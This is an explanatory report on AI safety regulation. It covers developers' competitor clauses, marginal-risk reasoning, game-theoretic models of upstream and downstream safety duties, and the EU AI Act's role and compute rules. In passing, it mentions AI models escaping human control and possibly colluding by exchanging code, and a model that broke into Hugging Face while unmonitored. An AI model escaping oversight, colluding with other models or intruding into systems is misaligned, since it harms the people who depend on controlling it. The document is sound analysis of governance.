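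If a careful company stops work until it can make its next model safe, and its competitors continue, the dangerous capability still arrives, perhaps a few months later. By then the careful company has lost customers and influence, and it can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The developers with the weakest protections determine how fast the field moves. On this view, one company's restraint could leave the world less safe than if the company had continued.

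Some safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic (2026) cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which judged it "currently not possible" to protect model weights from the most capable state attackers. RAND expected that this would require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would see the danger by the time such measures became necessary, but it found that they moved slowly and that its own test results were rarely clear enough to persuade them.

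Williams and Freund criticized the rewrite at first but came to accept much of this reasoning. They argue that Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and either fallen behind or used the escape clause. Using the clause would have encouraged the company to argue that it was adding little risk even when that was untrue. They prefer an open admission that the promise was conditional. But they think a pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted the collective action that Anthropic wants. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead is unlikely to have the same effect.

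Another weakness of the argument is that any developer can use it. Each company can believe that it is more responsible than its rivals and that the world is safer if it stays ahead. The argument also assumes that restraint is mostly a handicap, although Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff. Higher standards have sometimes spread, too. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, without waiting for others to do the same. This shows that developers have some room to act alone, but it does not refute the argument, because a short pause sets a developer back much less than the open-ended one Anthropic has in mind. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears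 has not yet arisen.

### What a company would have to establish

Even if the argument is right in principle, a company has to know that it applies. According to Williams and colleagues, the company must judge that the rival's model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

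Developers struggle to judge what even their own models can do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. For a rival's model, a developer may have little evidence beyond published test results, which may be incomplete, exaggerated or hard to compare with its own.

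Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. Companies keep some of them confidential, and a model's answers may not reveal measures its developer took before release. Two developers can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues say that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work. A company under commercial pressure is likely to make the errors that suit it, overestimating the rival's capabilities and underestimating the rival's safeguards. Joint testing could help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models. But none of the frameworks explains how the company would make these judgements.

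Open-weight models are an exception because rivals can download and test them. Their safeguards are also easy to remove, so once a capable open-weight model is released, other developers can keep citing it to justify relaxing their own safeguards.

### When total risk stays the same

The remaining judgement, about total risk, depends on the kind of harm. Competitor clauses make most sense for deliberate misuse. Suppose a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon, and one available model already provides everything an AI model could contribute. If the terrorist has a 5% chance of success with that model, that chance stays at 5% when a second or a tenth company relaxes its safeguards.

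Relaxing safeguards to match an unsafe model adds no risk only if attackers know about that model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing by combining it with another. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold. Suppose 60 of 100 would-be attackers know of an unsafe open-weight model and can run it, while the other 40 use only a famous chatbot. If the chatbot's developer relaxes its safeguards to match, the number of attackers with dangerous help rises from 60 to 100. Some of the original 60 may also benefit, because one model may be good at a step where the other is poor.

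Accidents follow a different pattern because they depend on how many people use unsafe models. If one developer's model gives dangerous medical advice once in every 100,000 conversations and a second developer lowers its standards to the same level, the second model will harm about as many people as the first, given equal use. The company's argument would have some force only if strict safeguards were driving its users to the unsafe rival, where they would face the same danger anyway.

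The argument is weakest for loss of control, where people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down. Here each model is a separate source of danger. Williams and colleagues note that if one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, two such models could double the probability. More exactly, if each of *n* models independently has a 1% chance, the chance that none causes such an event is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

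| Number of models | Chance of at least one disaster | Percentage points added by the last model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.99% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 4.90% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 9.56% | 0.91 |
| 20 | 18.21% | 0.83 |

The tenth model adds nearly as much risk as the first. If one of the ten developers made its model perfectly safe, the total risk would fall from about 9.6% to 8.6%. Anthropic is right that a single company can do nothing about the remaining 8.6%. But the presence of nine other developers doesn't make a company's own share any less real, and any of the ten could call its share small.

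The calculation assumes that the models fail independently, which may be wrong. Developers use similar methods and data, so their models could share a flaw. The total would be 1% if all ten models failed in exactly the same circumstances, and 10% if no two ever failed together. It could exceed 10% if the presence of other unsafe models raised each model's own chance of causing a disaster. Williams and colleagues suggest that models which escaped human control might amplify one another's harmful behaviour or exchange code. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but for this kind of risk a company would need a specific reason to believe that its own model added almost nothing to the total.

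### Sudden and gradual erosion

Safeguards could weaken across the industry even if every company judged marginal risk correctly. Williams and colleagues describe how this could happen suddenly or gradually.

In the sudden form, one developer abandons a standard and the others follow. If five companies have competitor clauses and a sixth releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, all five can cite that release to invoke their clauses at once. Each also has a commercial reason to act quickly, because a company that keeps expensive safeguards may fall behind those that drop them. The least responsible developer then sets the industry's standard, although the other five might all have preferred to keep the old one.

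Standards can also fall gradually, without such an event. Suppose that ten developers each have an independent 0.5% chance of causing a disaster, for a combined risk of about 4.9%. Over several years they relax their safeguards one at a time, and each company's risk rises to 1%. Each can truthfully report that its decision raised the combined risk by less than half a percentage point, but together they have almost doubled it, to 9.6%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of this "risk creep". A company that looks only at its own contribution will not notice the overall increase, so somebody has to track the combined risk.

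So far these are predictions. Williams and colleagues cite no case in which a company has invoked its clause. The closest real example is Anthropic's rewrite, when Anthropic weakened its commitments about future models because it expected that rivals might not match them. Many developers had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will now lower their own commitments without adopting the new reporting that came with the change.

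### What a common legal minimum would change

A legal minimum for safety would stop the companies it covers from lowering their standards below it, whatever their rivals did. They would also have less reason to try, since their competitors would bear similar costs. The companies themselves see the appeal. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers and for government measures that change their incentives. Anthropic's policy favours giving third parties the authority to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

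The early laws in California and the EU have already changed OpenAI's documents. Its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* contains the competitor clause, but the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators, does not. Under the second framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model without further measures if the risk left after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels. This framework does not list a rival's behaviour as a reason for lowering safeguards, but OpenAI still decides what level of risk is acceptable.

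Lawmakers can also reintroduce the comparison with other models. Williams and colleagues write that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models appears to let companies judge security risks relative to open-weight models, and they find it unclear whether the same applies to safety risks. A minimum standard with a fixed baseline, like the 2021 tools in OpenAI's biological threshold, would avoid this problem.

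How much a minimum safety standard helps depends on the kind of risk. Suppose the standard cut each developer's independent chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1%. With ten developers, the chance of at least one disaster would fall from 9.6% to about 1%, though it would rise to about 2% if the number of developers doubled. If one of the original ten stayed outside the law and kept its 1% risk, the total would be about 1.9%. The standard would help much less against misuse, because an attacker who needs only one unsafe model could use the one from the developer outside the law, whatever safeguards the other nine had.

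## Whether to regulate the model maker, the adapter or both

A legal minimum for safety can apply to the upstream developer, the downstream developer or both. One reason to regulate the downstream developer is that it knows what the product is for. But a rule for one company can also change how much the other does to make the product safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied this effect in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* using game theory, a method for working out what each party will do if it pursues its own interest and expects others to do the same. They found that a weak minimum on the downstream developer alone can make the product less safe than having no rule.

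A version of their paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026 and drew some press coverage, including Yildirim's *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (2026). In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the problem to a law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers. The suppliers might relax their own checks, since every restaurant has to inspect the food anyway.

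### How the game works

The game has an upstream developer, G, and a downstream developer, D. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for G, for D or for both. G then builds a model with safety level β₀. D raises the level to β₁ and sells the product, and the two companies divide the revenue in agreed shares. Either company can refuse to take part, in which case both get nothing. Their payoffs are:

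U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

U_G and U_D are the profits of G and D. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue r, and G receives a fraction δ of that revenue. The numbers c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety is for G and D, respectively. Costs rise with the square of the improvement, so each additional unit of safety costs more than the one before. The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between cases are meaningful.

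Solving the game starts with D, which moves last. With no rule, D adds safety until a further improvement would cost more than D's share of the extra revenue. D therefore adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁, regardless of how much G has added. G anticipates this and adds δr/2c₀. If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 and the product's safety is 0.5.

If D faces a minimum, it must reach that level or stay out of the market. It will comply as long as doing so doesn't lose it money. G can therefore calculate the least it has to invest to keep D in the market.

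### Five rules compared

The table applies these formulas to five possible rules, with r = c₀ = c₁ = 1 and δ = ½.

| Minimum safety | G invests (β₀) | D adds (β₁ − β₀) | Final safety (β₁) | G's payoff | D's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 on D | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 on G | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.1250 | 0.3125 |
| 1 on D | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.4142 | 0 |
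| 0.5 on G and 1 on D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

Laufer and colleagues work out the cases with no rule and with both minimums. They also use the minimum of 0.49 on D, but let the companies renegotiate their revenue shares after the regulator announces it. If the companies choose the split that gives the largest total profit, G receives 351/400 of the revenue and invests 0.245, and the product's safety is still 0.49. The other two cases, and the version of the 0.49 rule with equal shares, follow from the same formulas.

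### Why the weak rule backfires

With no rule, D adds 0.25 whatever G does, so if G cuts its investment, the finished product becomes less safe by the same amount and G loses revenue. Under a minimum safety level of 0.49, D has to make up any shortfall G leaves. If G stops investing altogether, it saves its entire cost of 0.0625, and its revenue falls only from 0.25 to 0.245. D's costs rise from 0.0625 to 0.2401, which leaves it almost no profit.

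A rule is weak, in this sense, if it sets a minimum at or below the level the companies would have reached anyway. In the example, a minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because G earns more by continuing to invest. Between 0.375 and 0.5, G stops investing and the product only just meets the legal minimum. The rule does the most damage just above 0.375, where it lowers safety by about a quarter. The harmful range is wider if G takes more of the revenue, starting at about 0.30 if G takes 80% and at 0.45 if G takes 20%.

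The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that with these payoff formulas, some weak minimum on D will backfire whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. They expect nearly the same proof to work if costs rise more steeply, such as with the cube of the investment.

A low requirement for G would not prevent the problem. If the regulator requires 0.1 from G and 0.49 from D, G cuts its investment from 0.25 to 0.1, and the product again ends up at 0.49. To stop G from cutting back, the regulator would have to require about 0.24, which is nearly what G invests voluntarily.

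Under a strict minimum on D alone, G invests slightly more than it would with no rule, because D would otherwise leave the market. According to Yildirim, the finding is that true safety requires strict rules that also target the companies that develop the models. The table doesn't quite support this, since a minimum of 1 on D alone produces the same safety as the rule for both companies. But D earns nothing under that minimum, so even a small additional expense, such as an audit fee, would drive it out. Giving D a larger share of the revenue would not help, because G would respond by investing less until D's profit was zero again.

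A minimum on G alone cannot backfire, but it can raise safety only to about 0.93. If the regulator requires more than about 0.68, G loses money and withdraws, and D adds only 0.25 voluntarily.

### Why both companies might want the rule

The rule for both companies doubles the product's safety and raises each company's profit from 0.1875 to 0.25, even though the companies could have chosen the same investments without it.

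The companies don't choose these contributions because neither can trust the other to follow through. Each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue it brings in, so both do too little. Suppose they agree to contribute 0.5 each. Once G has contributed, D earns 0.25 if it keeps its word and 0.3125 if it contributes only 0.25, which would leave G with 0.125. These are the payoffs in the table for a minimum on G alone, which binds G but not D. G expects this, so without a rule it never invests the 0.5.

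Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device, which makes a promise credible by removing the option of breaking it. The rule raises each company's profit by 0.0625, so each would pay up to that amount for it. This might help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

However, the rule that companies like best may be too weak for the public. In this example, their combined profit is highest when safety is 1. If the regulator raises both minimums in proportion, the companies remain better off than with no rule until safety reaches 1.5, but they would lobby against anything above 1. A regulator can't tell from these payoffs which level is best for society, because they don't include harm to patients or anyone else outside the two companies.

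### When performance matters too

Developers also spend money on making a model more capable. In their fuller version of the game, Laufer and colleagues let each company invest in both performance and safety. The two may be independent, help each other or get in each other's way. For each company, let c_αα and c_ββ be the cost of performance and of safety, let r_α and r_β be the revenue from each, and let c_αβ be positive if pursuing both together adds to the cost. The researchers prove that some weak rule on D will backfire if, for both companies:

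c_αβ < min(√(c_ααc_ββ), c_ααr_β/r_α, c_ββr_α/r_β)

The condition ensures that both companies would invest in both performance and safety without a rule. Suppose performance and safety cost the same (c_αα = c_ββ = 1) but buyers pay four times as much for performance. The limit on c_αβ is then 0.25. If the conflict between the two goals is any stronger, both companies put all their money into performance. A rule can't backfire in that case because neither company is doing voluntary safety work that it could cut.

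Rules for both companies can also raise both profits in the fuller game, but the proof needs the extra condition that safety and performance do not help each other too much. If they do, the market may already encourage enough investment in both, and stricter rules might improve safety without raising profits.

Negotiating a better division of revenue may not prevent a rule from backfiring. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 combinations of rules and revenue shares. They considered companies that chose the split with the largest total profit, the largest product of their profits, or the best result for whichever company did worse. Some rules backfired under all three methods.

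### Which conclusions survive without the assumptions

Both of the main results depend on buyers paying more for a safer product. A hospital may do so because mistakes cost it money, but much of the harm from a bad triage suggestion falls on the patient. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that deployers check AI systems too little when they bear only part of the cost of failure, and stop checking altogether as their share approaches zero. If buyers paid nothing extra for safety, neither developer would invest in it voluntarily, and a weak rule could not make things worse. The case for regulation would remain, and arguably become stronger, but the companies would have no reason to support a rule covering both of them, because it would only add to their costs.

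The game also treats safety as a single number, so D's work can replace G's, but real safety work is not always interchangeable. The medical-software company in the triage example can test the assistant on its own notes, but it can't remove dangerous material from the original training data. If D can do nothing about a particular fault, a minimum on D for that fault will not backfire, because G must deal with the fault or lose the sale. A minimum can still backfire if D can do the work but only at great expense. If safety costs D ten times as much as it costs G (c₁ = 10), a minimum of 0.17 on D lowers the product's safety from 0.275 to 0.17, because G still gains by leaving the costly part to D.

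Another simplification is that D can only add safety. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can reduce it, as the experiments on harmless training data showed. If D's changes damaged G's safeguards, the 0.75 in the table could fall below 0.5, so a minimum on G alone would not guarantee the safety level of the finished product. This strengthens the case for a minimum on D as well, provided it applies to the product after all changes.

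Nobody in the game is malicious. The backfiring result would still hold for ordinary businesses if some other people were malicious, because it occurs even when both companies obey the law. The commitment result is less robust. Someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model doesn't want a safe product and will ignore a minimum for downstream developers. Also, neither company can rely on the other's commitment if the regulator cannot enforce it.

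Another reason open-weight models fit the game poorly is that if G gives the model away and earns nothing from D's product, δ is 0 and G has no revenue from safety to begin with. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate game for laws that exempt open-source models. It examines how the legal definition of "open source" and the penalties affect whether an upstream developer releases its model and how much fine-tuning follows.

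### What happens when downstream companies compete

Laufer and colleagues mostly consider one downstream developer and leave competition as an open question. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one upstream provider and several competing downstream firms. The provider invests in safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms do their own safety work and decide how much to sell. In this model, a minimum safety standard for either the provider or the firms never lowers safety. A weak standard for the firms changes nothing, and under a strict one the provider invests at least as much in safety as before.

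Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier game's simpler costs and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining. The formulas suggest a more specific reason, that downstream firms respond differently when the provider does less. In Tsoy's game, each firm aims for a fixed level of safety. If its target is 10, the firm adds 6 when the provider supplies 4, and 7 when the provider supplies 3. Because firms already fill the gap without a rule, a minimum of 9 gives the provider no new opportunity to leave more of the work to them. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, D adds a fixed amount and fills the gap only if a rule makes it do so.

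The timing of payment also matters. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after investing, so the fee it can charge is lower if it leaves more work to its customers, whereas G's share of revenue does not fall when G cuts back. Real contracts could resemble either arrangement. A large customer may be able to demand a lower price for a less safe model, but a small medical-software company that pays a standard price per request probably can't, which puts it closer to D's position.

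Tsoy's result applies to frequent, less serious errors that more training data can reduce, not to catastrophes. Tsoy also assumes that the downstream firms are alike and that access to the AI model doesn't let one of them drive out the others. Like Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and finds that very strict rules can push companies out of the market. Extending the analysis to several kinds of safety gives similar results for each, so the finding that regulation doesn't backfire does not depend on treating safety as a single number.

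Tsoy finds a reason to intervene at the model provider even when backfiring is not a concern. The provider's safety work benefits every firm that uses its model, but the fees those firms pay don't fully reward that work, so the provider may invest too little. The firms would gain if they could collectively pay the provider to do more. A moderate minimum safety requirement for the provider, or a subsidy, can bring investment closer to the level that is best for the industry.

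Making the provider pay for accidents may achieve less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economics of accident law to argue that a company able to reduce a harm will do too little if it bears none of the cost. Yet in Tsoy's game, moving part of the firms' existing liability to the provider leaves safety unchanged, because the provider recovers the money through higher fees. These two findings can both be right if the effect of provider liability depends on how well contracts already pass accident costs back to the provider. Where contracts do this badly, making the provider directly liable should matter more.

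Rules on the use of AI can also affect its design in ways that are hard to predict. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) analyses a game between an AI firm and a physician who uses its tool. The tool works less well for disadvantaged patients, and the physician may be liable if it leads to the wrong treatment. As liability rises, the physician may use the tool too much, then too little, then too much again, partly because the firm changes the tool's design in response. The paper concludes that standards for the tool need to be paired with measures that govern its use.

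### Setting minimums without knowing the starting point

To avoid setting too weak a rule, a regulator needs to know how safe products would be without it, which is hard to establish and differs between uses. Laufer and colleagues give an example with one upstream developer and three downstream developers in different fields, in which a single minimum safety level of 1.2 for the downstream developers makes two of the three products less safe. The same minimum can be strict for a careless industry and weak for a careful one, so it is most likely to backfire where products were already safest.

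If the regulator is unsure of the starting point, a minimum safety standard for the upstream developer is less risky. In both games, it can drive the developer out of the market if it is too strict, but it doesn't lead anyone to make the product less safe. A downstream minimum can then address dangers that depend on how the product is used, and it should be clearly stricter than what companies in that field already do.

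These recommendations rest on theory. Laufer notes in Fast Company Middle East that the game does not measure the effect of any existing law or show whether audits, taxes or liability would work best. A regulator could check directly whether upstream developers cut their medical testing after a rule for medical-software companies came into force, and whether their prices fell to match.

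## How laws assign duties by role and reassign them

The EU's AI Act comes closer than any other existing law to binding both upstream and downstream developers. It assigns duties by role. A business can hold several roles at once, and it can take on a new one by altering a product or using it for a new purpose. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act, revising some of the duties and postponing many of them.

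### The roles in the EU AI Act

The main role is the provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and offers it, paid or free, under their own name or trademark.

The Act treats models and systems separately. The model is the trained component, and the system is the product built around it, such as a chatbot. A company that trains a model and sells a chatbot based on it is the provider of both, while a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model is normally the provider of only the system.

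Under the guideline in the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

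The heaviest duties for AI systems apply to those the Act classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, for instance in hiring, education or law enforcement. Others are products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, or safety components of such products. The provider has to manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data and make human oversight possible. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal demonstration that the system meets the requirements. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists further steps, including a signed declaration, the CE mark found on other regulated goods, registration, and correction of faults.

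An importer is an EU-based company that brings in a system carrying a foreign company's name. It must check that the foreign provider has completed the conformity assessment and supplied the required documents and marking. A distributor supplies other companies' systems further along the chain and has a lighter version of the same duty. Neither may supply a system that it has reason to believe breaks the rules. These checks are better at catching missing paperwork than a faulty model, because neither company has to repeat the provider's tests.

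According to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform others if a risk appears. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them.

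The Act leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who strips the safeguards from a model and uses it privately has no duties as a deployer, although criminal law may still apply.

### When the duties start

| Date | Duties that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
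| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those providers; most duties to disclose AI use to the public |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems sold before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties of providers, importers, distributors and deployers for systems that are high-risk because of their use |
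| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for systems that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products |

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. The European Union postponed them because, according to its amendment, technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* shows that the delay covers a whole part of the Act, including Article 25, under which one party can become the provider of another's system. As a result, in December 2026 the Commission can fine a company for neglecting its duties as a model provider, but an employer that uses the model to rank job applicants does not yet have a deployer's duties for high-risk systems.

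A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. For example, a vendor could release a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. Few AI products stay unchanged for that long, so the value of this grace period depends on how regulators interpret "significant".

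The ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 applies differently to providers and deployers. A provider may not market a system that is intended to make the prohibited images, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. It must anticipate users bypassing the safeguards, but only by means that need no significant technical modification. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such images, including by defeating its safeguards. The ban goes some way towards the law that the Internet Watch Foundation wanted against models fine-tuned for abuse imagery. But it covers AI systems, and it is less clear how it applies to someone who posts only a model's weights.

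### How Article 25 changes who the provider is

The European Commission's *Article 25* gives the amended text. A deployer, distributor, importer or anyone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system by doing any of the following:

- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently
- substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards
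- changing the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new one. Under the July 2026 amendment, the original provider must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. A month earlier, Schnurr (2026) had complained in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), that the scope of this help was undefined. The amendment addresses much of that complaint, but it sets no deadline for the help and does not specify who pays for it.

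An original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr notes that the law does not settle what form this statement should take, or whether the company must back it with technical barriers.

A separate paragraph covers companies that supply parts of a high-risk system, such as models, tools or services. They must sign a written agreement with the system's provider on the information and access the provider needs. This paragraph has no equivalent opt-out, so a company that has forbidden high-risk uses might still owe help as a supplier. Companies that publish free, open-source tools need no such agreement, but this exception does not cover general-purpose models. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may publish optional template contract terms.

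### A retailer that builds a hiring tool

Suppose a retailer pays for a general chatbot to help its staff draft letters and summarise reports. The chatbot company is the provider and the retailer is a deployer. The personnel department then writes a standard prompt for using the chatbot to turn a job description and a batch of CVs into a ranked shortlist.

Schnurr describes a nearly identical case and concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The retailer has given the system a purpose on the high-risk list, even though it has not changed the model's weights and may have written only a page of text. From December 2027 it would need to complete a conformity assessment. It would also have a deployer's duties, because it uses the tool itself.

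To assess the tool, the retailer needs to know, for example, whether the chatbot marks down applicants with foreign names or gaps in their employment. It can run its own trials, but the chatbot company knows more about the system's faults. That company must share what it knows and allow testing, unless it has forbidden high-risk uses. In that case, the retailer can still expect the general documentation that model providers must give to companies building on their models, but it cannot demand further help under the cooperation rule.

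If the retailer sells the tool to a supermarket chain, the chain is a deployer as long as it uses the tool as supplied. The chain probably becomes the provider if it adds a feature that judges applicants from video recordings and the retailer's assessment did not anticipate this. The retailer, as the original provider, would then have to help the chain. Yet Schnurr finds no direct duty on the chain to tell the retailer about the change, so the retailer might keep updating the tool without knowing about the video feature.

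The role can also stay with the chatbot company from the beginning. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on a system's intended purpose. Under the draft, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. A chatbot company therefore has a strong reason to exclude hiring in its instructions and terms of service. If the exclusion is clear enough, it may also release the company from having to help a retailer that ignores it.

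That would leave the most demanding duties with the company that knows least about the model. It resembles the case in the game by Laufer and colleagues where only the downstream developer must meet a minimum, so the upstream developer could save money by doing less. The Act differs from that case because it also imposes separate duties on model providers. But for a model below the systemic-risk threshold, those duties mainly cover documentation, copyright and transparency, and they set no minimum for how fairly the model ranks job applicants.

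### Uses and updates near the line

Many employers will not build a tool, but their staff may use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare applicants' degrees while ranking candidates themselves. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this use makes the employer a provider, and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary deployers into providers.

Under the draft guidelines, according to Mayer Brown, a system that only directs a recruiter to relevant information may count as preparatory and escape the high-risk rules, while one that gives a specific recommendation does not. A system that turns a human's list of qualifications into a job description may also be exempt, but one that decides which qualifications the job requires is high-risk. In practice, an employee can move from a use that may be exempt to a high-risk one by asking the assistant one more question.

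It can be equally hard to tell when a change to a high-risk system is substantial. A change counts only if the original assessment did not foresee or plan for it, and if it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose that the provider assessed. Schnurr gives several borderline cases for a hiring tool, any of which could change who gets an interview. An employer might start using the tool for every kind of job, retrain it on the past year's applications or lower the score needed to reach the shortlist. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer version.

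Because the test refers back to the original assessment, a provider can reduce its later work by planning for a wide range of changes at the start. If it plans narrowly, customers who adapt the system are more likely to become providers themselves. Schnurr calls how widely to plan a strategic choice. The original provider therefore has considerable influence over its customers' legal position, which they may not notice when they sign the contract.

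Some risks arise without anyone making a substantial modification. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to raise the alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The second system uses the first one's scores to set its alarm thresholds. The company behind the first system updates it with data from more recent patients, as planned in its assessment, and the scores become more accurate for elderly people. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has altered it. The update could therefore harm patients through the second system, as the faulty transcription model could by distorting sepsis estimates.

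Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. This would catch a single system that changes gradually, but someone would have to retest the connected systems together to catch the hospital's problem. The hospital is the obvious choice to do this because it knows which systems it has connected, but every vendor would need to tell it about updates in advance.

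### The one-third rule for modified models

Different rules determine when a downstream developer becomes the provider of a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, this happens when the developer's modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

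For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning typically takes under 1% of the original training compute, which for this model is less than 10²³ FLOP. Even a modification at the top of that range would need 33 times as much compute to reach the threshold. The European Commission intends this result, and says that most fine-tuning will not bring a developer under the model rules. A developer that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data.

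The rule can give companies very different duties for using the same amount of compute. A company that trains a new language model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP has a model provider's duties, because it uses 30 times the amount that normally makes a model general-purpose. A company that uses the same amount to modify a 10²⁵ FLOP model has none of these duties, because it falls just below the threshold for modifications. The difference is partly justified because the original provider has already documented most of the second model, but its documents do not describe what the modification added.

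Computing power is also a poor measure of how much a model has changed. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is at half the systemic-risk threshold. An enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 would make it perform like a model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and most enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' study had larger gains. If the enhancement used 1% as much computing power as the original training, the total would rise only to 5.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model would remain well below the threshold, and the modifier far below the one-third line. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but it would first have to learn what the model can do.

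Removing safeguards can take even less compute. Williams and colleagues' test would require the hypothetical security company to register, but a few hours of fine-tuning would not normally make it a model provider under the one-third rule, and its product might not be on the high-risk list either.

A modifier who cannot know or estimate how much computing the original training used must apply a fixed threshold. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives this as a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. The fixed threshold can be stricter than the ordinary one. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the ordinary threshold is about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but a modifier who cannot estimate the original figure must use about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

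The one-third rule appears to be unchanged, since Schnurr still cited the July 2025 guidelines in June 2026. Mayer Brown gives 2026 dates for guidelines on the same subject, but these are probably mistaken, because the Commission gives a different date and the law firm describes the same 10²³ FLOP criterion. A change may be coming, since LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. If the Commission raised the 10²⁵ threshold, the fixed threshold for modifiers of the most advanced models would presumably rise too.

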